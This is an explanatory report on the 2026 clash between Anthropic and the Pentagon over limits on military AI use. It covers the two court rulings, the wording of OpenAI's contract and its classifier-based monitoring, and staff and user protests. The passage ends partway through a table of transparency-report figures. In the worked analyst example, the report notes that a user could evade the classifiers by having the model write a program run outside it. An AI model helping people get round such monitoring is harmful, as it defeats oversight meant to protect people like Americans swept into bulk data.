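In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop two limits on military use, and it lost its military business. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work on terms that it says protect those two limits and a third. Two courts reached opposite results in Anthropic's dispute. OpenAI published enough of its contract for outsiders to examine the wording.

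### How the talks broke down

Anthropic's terms for Claude had always included its two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to facts that neither side disputed before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. With those limits in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon then awarded the company its July 2025 agreement.

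The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In a memo, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

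Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

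Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. His objections were narrow. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he objected to using AI to combine purchased records about Americans into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This is legal now, so an "all lawful uses" clause would have let the Pentagon use Claude for it.

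At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

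Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. Michael had emailed the company that same morning about its latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One dates from a 2010 debate in Congress about hackers and counterfeit parts in military computer systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in the district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

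Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked all of the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The older law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly while negotiating a contract.

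The government's explanation of the danger also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had shown that it can't reach a deployed model, he wrote only about the risk from future versions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining reason was that it didn't trust the company.

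Lin found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth was required to consider less drastic measures, such as ending the contract, but the court record contained no sign that he had. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She asked whether the company's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and whether the government would have acted the same way without them. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years. Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute reached the press, and when he announced it he attacked the company's "arrogance" and "ideology". Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic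 was behaving in a hostile manner "through the press".

In her ruling, however, Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic whenever it chose.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

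At the May hearing, the same judges disagreed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

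On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

That worry doesn't fit Anthropic's two limits well. Lin had found them purely contractual, so Claude would have kept running if the Pentagon had ignored them. Katsas's point applies better to values trained into a model, which can make it refuse a request. But OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, and it said publicly that it would not give the Pentagon models without safety training. The Pentagon could answer that it trusts OpenAI, but not Anthropic, to fix an unwanted refusal. The majority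 was willing to defer to that kind of judgment, while Lin wanted evidence for it.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on separate orders under laws that define the danger differently. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the Pentagon didn't have to treat Anthropic as an adversary. 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese business report, explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic lacked a bad motive. The court held that the 2018 Act doesn't require the Pentagon to show one.

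| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 Act |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the Pentagon need to show a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it deny Anthropic a fair process? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down this designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Left this designation in force |

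The different definitions don't explain the disagreement about free speech and fair process. Both courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events and reached opposite conclusions. Neither court has authority over the other, so both rulings bind the government for now. Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors build for it. Other federal agencies may use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for work unrelated to the military.

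On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth, who cited urgency, wrongly skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

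By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Even if it did, the designation would normally stay in force until the full court ruled. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

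The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cited this as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage. 杨 reported that in early September the commerce secretary said Anthropic had settled its differences with the government, and the Pentagon replied that it still listed the company as a risk.

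### The price of refusing

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Amodei said in his statement that the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Hegseth's order to contractors threatened to cost Anthropic much more, because many large American companies do some business with the military.

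Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%. It estimated the loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

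These are a litigant's own forecasts, and Lin's order in March prevented much of the harm they describe. The government argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and Lin replied that her order had been protecting the company at the time. The actual cost is probably well below the forecast, but no public figure separates it from the company's other gains and losses.

The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. If Lin's view prevails, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks little more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. If the D.C. Circuit's view prevails, the Pentagon can also make its contractors remove the developer's models from military systems, without showing that the developer meant any harm. This power matters most to a company that sells through contractors, as Anthropic did through Palantir. Law360's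 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands.

Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for airing the dispute in public, not for the position it took in the private talks. If she was right, explaining a refusal to the public was riskier than refusing in private, and users would be less likely to hear about the next refusal. The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim, so companies can't be sure that going public adds to the risk.

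### The clauses OpenAI published

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says that it told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer the same terms to every developer. OpenAI's own red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" score. Whether the contract protects these red lines depends on its wording.

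OpenAI's terms let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and add the phrase "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The military decides its own operational requirements and writes many of the protocols, so the added phrase gives OpenAI little to hold the Pentagon to.

The Pentagon agreed not to use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This ban applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it applies only to decisions that already need a person's approval. Anthropic's limit on weapons didn't depend on Pentagon policy.

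OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon can't escape a limit by loosening a rule later. The published text supports this best on weapons testing, where it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The ban on directing weapons mentions only "Department policy", with no date. Freezing the rules also keeps their gaps, so the contract allows whatever today's rules allow.

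For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives when it handles private information, all of which it must already obey. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, so it might allow monitoring under some constraint, such as a supervisor's written approval. And since intelligence agencies treat data from brokers as publicly available, the Pentagon could argue that this data isn't "private information."

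The Pentagon may not use the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act and other law. The Act already restricts the use of the army as a police force, so this term too repeats an existing limit.

After criticism, OpenAI added two sentences on 2 March that go further. The first prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

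The mention of bought data is the most valuable part of the contract for someone like Dana. Agencies can lawfully buy her location records, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't have protected her. The Pentagon could argue that the first sentence forbids only what the law forbids, because it begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". But then the reference to bought data would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings. On the better reading, OpenAI obtained a limit on a lawful use, which is what Anthropic had asked for.

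The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" narrow that limit. An agency that buys a large foreign dataset may obtain many Americans' records without seeking them, as Laperruque argued, using the example of the prayer app. OpenAI could fairly reply that nearly every large foreign dataset includes some Americans, so a ban on all accidental collection would rule out most intelligence work with such data. The contract could still have required the Pentagon to delete or mask Americans' records once an analyst notices them. The published clauses do not directly require this, though the Pentagon's own rules limit how analysts may handle such records.

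The protection covers "U.S. persons and nationals", which means citizens, permanent residents and a small group of others, such as people born in American Samoa. It covers Dana but not a Korean student living next door on a temporary visa.

OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", won't use the service without a new agreement. This assurance appears in OpenAI's summary but not in the contract language OpenAI quotes, so outsiders can't tell whether it is binding or how it defines an intelligence agency. The definition matters because intelligence analysts also work in ordinary military commands. U.S. Special Operations Command, for example, is not an intelligence agency, but it bought access to a location-tracking tool.

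### The safeguards OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI argues that its agreement protects people better than Anthropic's did because it doesn't depend on contract wording alone. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud and controls a "safety stack", software around the model that includes classifiers. These programs score each request or answer for signs of a forbidden use, and can block the exchange or alert someone. OpenAI also has staff with security clearances working on the project. It claims this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

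The court record partly supports the comparison. Anthropic's military version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the software couldn't block anything. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have had no technical means of finding out. OpenAI accepted weaker wording in exchange for a better chance of noticing a breach.

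It's hard to judge how much better, because OpenAI hasn't published what its classifiers look for on the Pentagon's systems or how often they miss it. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March, according to a news report that the government submitted to Lin. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, and he knew less about the contract than OpenAI did.

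OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, and that it doesn't install its models on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. This rules out a drone that runs ChatGPT's underlying model after losing contact with its base, but not a model in a data centre that picks targets and sends them to a drone by radio. The remaining protection against that is the clause on human control, which depends on Pentagon policy.

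OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, though it doesn't expect to need to. OpenAI would have to know about a breach before it could act on it.

### One analyst and one dataset

Suppose an intelligence analyst at a special operations command is looking for the associates of an arms smuggler in a Mediterranean port. The command has bought location records for two million phones that have passed through the area, including where they went before and afterwards. About 1% of the phones, or 20,000, belong to Americans. One of these belongs to Dana, who went there on holiday with her weather app running.

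The analyst loads the file and searches it with an OpenAI model. The smuggler took a ferry and visited a market on the same day, as did the owners of 400 other phones. If Americans are as common among these owners as in the whole file, four of the 400 are American, including Dana.

| What the analyst asks the model to do | Words that apply | Does the contract allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| List every phone that was at the ferry terminal and the market that day | "all lawful purposes", "intentionally" | Yes. The analyst has a foreign intelligence purpose and isn't looking for Americans |
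| Work out where the owners of all 400 phones live | "deliberate", "U.S. persons" | Unclear. The search will locate American homes, but the analyst hasn't singled out Americans |
| Trace the phone that went home to Ohio over the past six months | "deliberate tracking", "commercially acquired" | Probably not, if the owner is a U.S. person |

The exclusion of agencies like the NSA doesn't help Dana, because the analyst works for a military command. Her nationality isn't in the file, and the Pentagon's intelligence rules generally presume that a person abroad is foreign and a person in the United States is American, unless there is evidence to the contrary. So the analyst may treat Dana as a foreigner while she is at the market and should treat her as an American once her phone reaches Ohio. Even then, the Pentagon could argue that existing law lets it investigate an American with suspected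 links to a foreign smuggler, and that the words "Consistent with applicable laws" preserve that power.

The analyst would know about all three requests, and so might a supervisor or auditor who checked the logs. OpenAI's classifiers might flag the third, since it concerns one phone and an address in Ohio. They would have little reason to flag the first, because its wording would be the same if the file contained no Americans. The analyst could also ask the model to write a search program and run it separately, in which case the model would never receive any locations.

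A cleared OpenAI employee who saw the third request could object to the Pentagon or report it within the company. Secrecy rules would normally stop the employee from telling Dana or a journalist. Dana would have no reason to suspect anything, and without evidence she couldn't sue. The case would be less clear in one respect under Anthropic's terms, because no published definition of "mass" surveillance settles whether 20,000 Americans in a foreign file are enough to count. Anthropic would also have seen none of the three requests.

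All of these clauses govern what the military does with the model. They don't address whether OpenAI trained it on users' chats, and Anthropic's two limits didn't address training either. If Dana had used ChatGPT with the training setting on, her chats could have helped train the model that put her phone on the list of 400, without anyone breaching the contract.

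## What protest by employees and users has changed

OpenAI added two sentences on surveillance to its Pentagon contract three days after announcing the deal. During those three days, Americans deleted ChatGPT from their phones in unusual numbers, and OpenAI employees were signing a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Employees have protested against military work at the largest technology companies since 2018, and users joined them in 2026. Protests have occasionally ended a contract, but the companies went ahead with most of the deals that protesters opposed.

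| Case | What people asked for | How many took part | What the company did | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | An end to work on drone footage | Thousands signed a petition; several resigned | Let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Project Nimbus, Google | An end to cloud services for Israel's government and military | About 50 lost their jobs in 2024, by the protesters' count | Kept the contract | Contract still in force |
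| Microsoft and Israel, 2025 | An end to work for Israel's military | Unknown; about a dozen lost their jobs or were arrested | Cut off some services to one unit | The unit had already moved its data |
| Joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff, February 2026 | No domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight | Nearly 1,000 | Both signed Pentagon deals; OpenAI tightened its wording | Both deals stand |
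| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | No classified military work | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Signed the deal the same day | Deal stands |
| ChatGPT users, February and March 2026 | No single demand | US deletions almost quadrupled in a day | OpenAI tightened its wording | No public figures on how long users stayed away |

### Two contracts that companies cut back

Google's management at first defended its work on Project Maven but then decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). This is the best evidence that staff can change a company's decisions, because management gave up work it had defended and no one else was pressing it nearly as hard. Later that year Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner attributes this to the principles Google adopted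 after the protest, though Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required certifications.

The protesters kept Google out of Maven, but the Pentagon continued to use the programme to analyse drone footage with AI.

Microsoft's case began on 6 August 2025, when The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft's standard terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so it was enforcing an existing rule.

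Staff had been protesting for months by then. Microsoft had fired some of them and police had arrested others, about a dozen people in all, according to The New Arab. AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* points out that the company had taken the opposite position a few months before the withdrawal. The evidence changed in August. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft couldn't have found itself, because it had promised not to look at customers' content. The protests may still have mattered, since Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, and a company with quiet staff might have reviewed the story more slowly.

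The withdrawal did less to stop the surveillance than headlines suggested. According to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August story, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't comment. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplies other products to Israel's defence ministry. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any business that contributes to abuses.

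### Deals that went ahead

Google couldn't easily have copied Microsoft. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google says the work isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

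In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people within days and more soon afterwards, and kept the contract. Another dismissal is now the subject of a legal claim in Britain. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), published by the legal campaign group Foxglove, gives the account of a DeepMind engineer who says Google fired him for objecting to the military use of its AI.

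The 2026 letters drew more signatures but were no more successful in influencing contracts. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Google and OpenAI employees began signing a joint letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 names, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

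Sam Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). He was already negotiating with the Pentagon, according to the news site Hvylya's summary of The Atlantic's account, and OpenAI announced its deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

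Google took two months longer to sign a deal for classified military work. On 27 April more than 600 of its employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Sundar Pichai to reject such work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day.

Earlier protests may have contributed to the delay. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because it had abandoned Maven and partly because its researchers had signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Staff can evidently make their employer look unreliable to a military customer. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so the delay probably did it little harm.

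Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest on 11 February 2026, before any of these letters. It did so after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, though it officially cited a lack of resources. The reviewers could object to the contest because they knew what the technology was for. Under a contract for any lawful use, they have no such specific purpose to judge, which is one of Turner's main complaints about the April deal.

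### Why Google's staff had less power in 2026

Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry. She said Google had learned from 2018 and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. By April 2026, Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished the one company that refused. The 2026 letters had fewer signatures than the 2018 petition. Because these changes overlapped, comparing the two years can't show which mattered most.

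Turner had expected a petition to fail and tried to win over Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whom the company could hardly replace. He gathered about 250 signatures asking Dean to oppose a deal and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Dean signed the court brief, but Turner guesses from the weakness of Google's contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Dean may instead have made a threat that failed.

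Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Mayrhofer's complaint that management had lost its moral compass became the headline of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Two DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, followed in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) excerpts a BBC interview in which a current DeepMind employee said that people at the start of their careers could fill such jobs. Resignations can also remove the people most likely to object to the next contract.

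Other DeepMind staff in Britain are trying to form a union. In May, 98% of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed the plan, though the company's employees as a whole hadn't voted, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The staff seeking a union want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. On 12 November, two unions asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot of about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

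Even if employees win the ballot, their union might not be able to negotiate over the contracts. DeepMind says a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. Steinhorn argues that staff would still have strong leverage because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company fears losing them.

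### Users who left ChatGPT

On 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, US users deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often than the day before. This figure comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the app-data firm Sensor Tower. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775% the same day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

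Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US the same day and was still first on Monday 2 March. It also reached first place in six other countries, including Germany and Canada, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Claude's US downloads that week were roughly 20 times their January level.

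App rankings don't show why people download an app, and Similarweb warned that politics might not explain the whole increase. Claude entered the top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, 9to5Mac reported. But Claude had fallen out of the top 20 by 22 February, so the advertising can't easily account for its rise to first place a week later. The timing suggests that the Pentagon dispute drove the rise, but while some new users may have been protesting against OpenAI, others may have first heard of Claude through the news coverage.

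The deletions are better evidence of protest, since a person has to decide to remove an app, but they were probably few compared with ChatGPT's number of users. If 50,000 Americans delete the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to 197,500. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide after the backlash, so fewer than one in a thousand would have left that day.

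These figures cover a few days. No public figures show how many people cancelled paid subscriptions, how much revenue OpenAI lost or how many of the new users were still using Claude that summer. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the deal as a possible victory for OpenAI's biggest rival. If the gain in users lasted, it would have offset part of what Anthropic lost by refusing the Pentagon.

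### Effects on contract wording

OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract, and Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. Protest can't explain all of the deal's safeguards, because OpenAI already wanted the cloud-only arrangement and the cleared staff before the announcement, according to the Axios report on Altman's red lines. The two sentences on surveillance of Americans came after the announcement. By then users, employees and lawyers were all objecting, and outsiders can't tell whose objections mattered most.

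Google's contract is a rough comparison for OpenAI's. Google employees made much the same demands about the same customer that spring, but the deal drew less public attention than OpenAI's, and there was no comparable rush to delete Gemini. Google's agreement says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a real guarantee on some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not.

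That difference is consistent with users having more influence than staff, but it could also have other causes. OpenAI was negotiating to replace a supplier the Pentagon was expelling, while by April Google was one of several companies the Pentagon could choose from.

### What staff and the public learned

Google didn't announce the April deal to its employees. Turner heard about it shortly before midnight in a group chat, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues still didn't know. Google's public statements on the subject were mostly responses to reporters.

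The clearest gain on disclosure is that former Google employees have more freedom to criticise the company. Google's contracts forbade staff to do so for life, a rule Liguori broke by publishing her reasons for resigning. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. Early in November, Breese reported, a Google executive told UK staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Liguori's publicity won this change in about two weeks, which 600 signatures had not done, perhaps because it was a minor concession for Google. The change could still help users, who depend on people inside these companies to find out about unannounced deals.

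### Where user data came in

None of the main demands concerned training on users' data. The employees at Google and OpenAI asked for limits on how the military uses models, and most of those limits protected only Americans. Google staff who wrote to Dean said in a footnote that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of "any citizens of the world". They left this out of the letter itself to improve their chances, a choice Turner now regrets.

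His own proposal came closer to protecting someone like Dana. It would have stopped a customer from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation, whatever their nationality. That would cover the records from her weather app but not the use of her chats to train the model. In a memo to senior colleagues, Turner wrote that Google had voluntarily given a student protester's information to the immigration authorities. He cited this as evidence that Google would give in to the Pentagon, but he didn't ask for a rule about it.

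The people who left ChatGPT had no joint demand, and deleting the app from a phone does not delete the account or its stored chats. Protesters may have ignored the use of chats for training because no leading developer tells users that a model trained on their chats goes to the military. People objected to Pokémon Go scans in 2026 after a newspaper linked the scans to military use.

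## Which commitments a user can check

Players learned what had happened to their Pokémon Go scans because a newspaper traced them. Similarly, users can't act on a breach of most promises about user data and military customers until someone inside the company or the government reveals it.

| Promise | Who could detect a breach | Evidence they would need | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not sell your data" | An employee, a buyer, or a journalist who finds the records for sale | A contract, a payment or the records themselves | An FTC order or a state fine; in the EU, up to 4% of worldwide revenue |
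| "Opted-out chats are not trained on" | The company's engineers, a regulator or a court, but rarely a user | Training logs, or a planted text that the model repeats | As above, and possibly deletion of the model or a class action |
| "The scans are not in this model" | Niantic Spatial, and any partner that it allows to see its records | A list of the datasets and older weights behind that version | A dispute with the partner; little for players unless a regulator finds deception |
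| "Our tools will not be used for domestic surveillance" | Pentagon auditors, congressional committees and sometimes OpenAI's cleared staff | Classified logs of requests and answers | OpenAI could end the contract; users would get nothing |
| "Agencies like the NSA do not use it" | OpenAI, the agencies and the congressional intelligence committees | A new agreement or account records, probably classified | Unknown, because the clauses OpenAI published don't include this promise |

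A sale of records is the easiest breach to catch, because someone outside the company then has the records. Dana can check for one by giving the chatbot company an email address that she uses nowhere else. If strangers start writing to it, either the company has shared the address or someone has stolen it. This check can miss a sale of her chats, because the buyer would have no reason to write to her.

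Nobody has yet made the promise about scans for the model that Vantor will field, so players have nothing to hold either company to.

The promises about surveillance and the NSA concern classified work, so the people who could check them usually can't tell the public what they find. A member of an intelligence committee could question officials about a breach in a closed hearing but couldn't describe it to voters. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative to help oversight bodies build the expertise and tools to examine such uses. These bodies probably need the help, but OpenAI supplies the agencies they oversee, so it has an interest in what they learn to look for.

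Outsiders have also sued for records about the use of AI by the Defense Department and the NSA. *Parties*, from the legal publisher Mealey's, describes two such lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Records are hard to get from the NSA, which can often refuse even to confirm that they exist. The public learned of the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model from the press.

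### What a user can find out alone

Dana can ask OpenAI for a copy of her data. OpenAI reports receiving 1,633,986 such requests worldwide in 2024 and denying 534 (*California privacy rights reporting*, 2026). The copy can show her what the company stores and could therefore have to hand over, but not which models trained on the data or who bought those models.

A user in Berlin can ask a chatbot company who has received her personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who ask this are generally entitled to names, not just categories such as "business partners". If the company had passed her chats to a defence contractor, it would normally have to name the contractor. But it could truthfully leave out an army that had bought only a model.

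Companies also promise to tell users about government requests for their data. Anthropic makes exceptions when it believes the law forbids telling them, in emergencies, and when a child is at risk. National security demands usually bar the company from telling the user, so a lack of notice is weak evidence that no agency has requested the data.

Users can at least compare the policies before choosing a service. OpenAI asks for a warrant "or equivalent" before it discloses chats. In the lecture *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the Stanford scholar Pfefferkorn (2026) calls xAI's policy more ambiguous because it asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Users can't tell whether a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, would be enough to obtain their chats. EFF thinks Anthropic could be more precise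 too.

### What transparency reports count

OpenAI and Anthropic count two main kinds of government demand in their transparency reports. Non-content requests are for account details such as names, email addresses and payment records. Content requests are for chats and files.

| Period | Non-content requests to OpenAI | Content requests to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 |
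| January–June 2025 | 119 | 26 |
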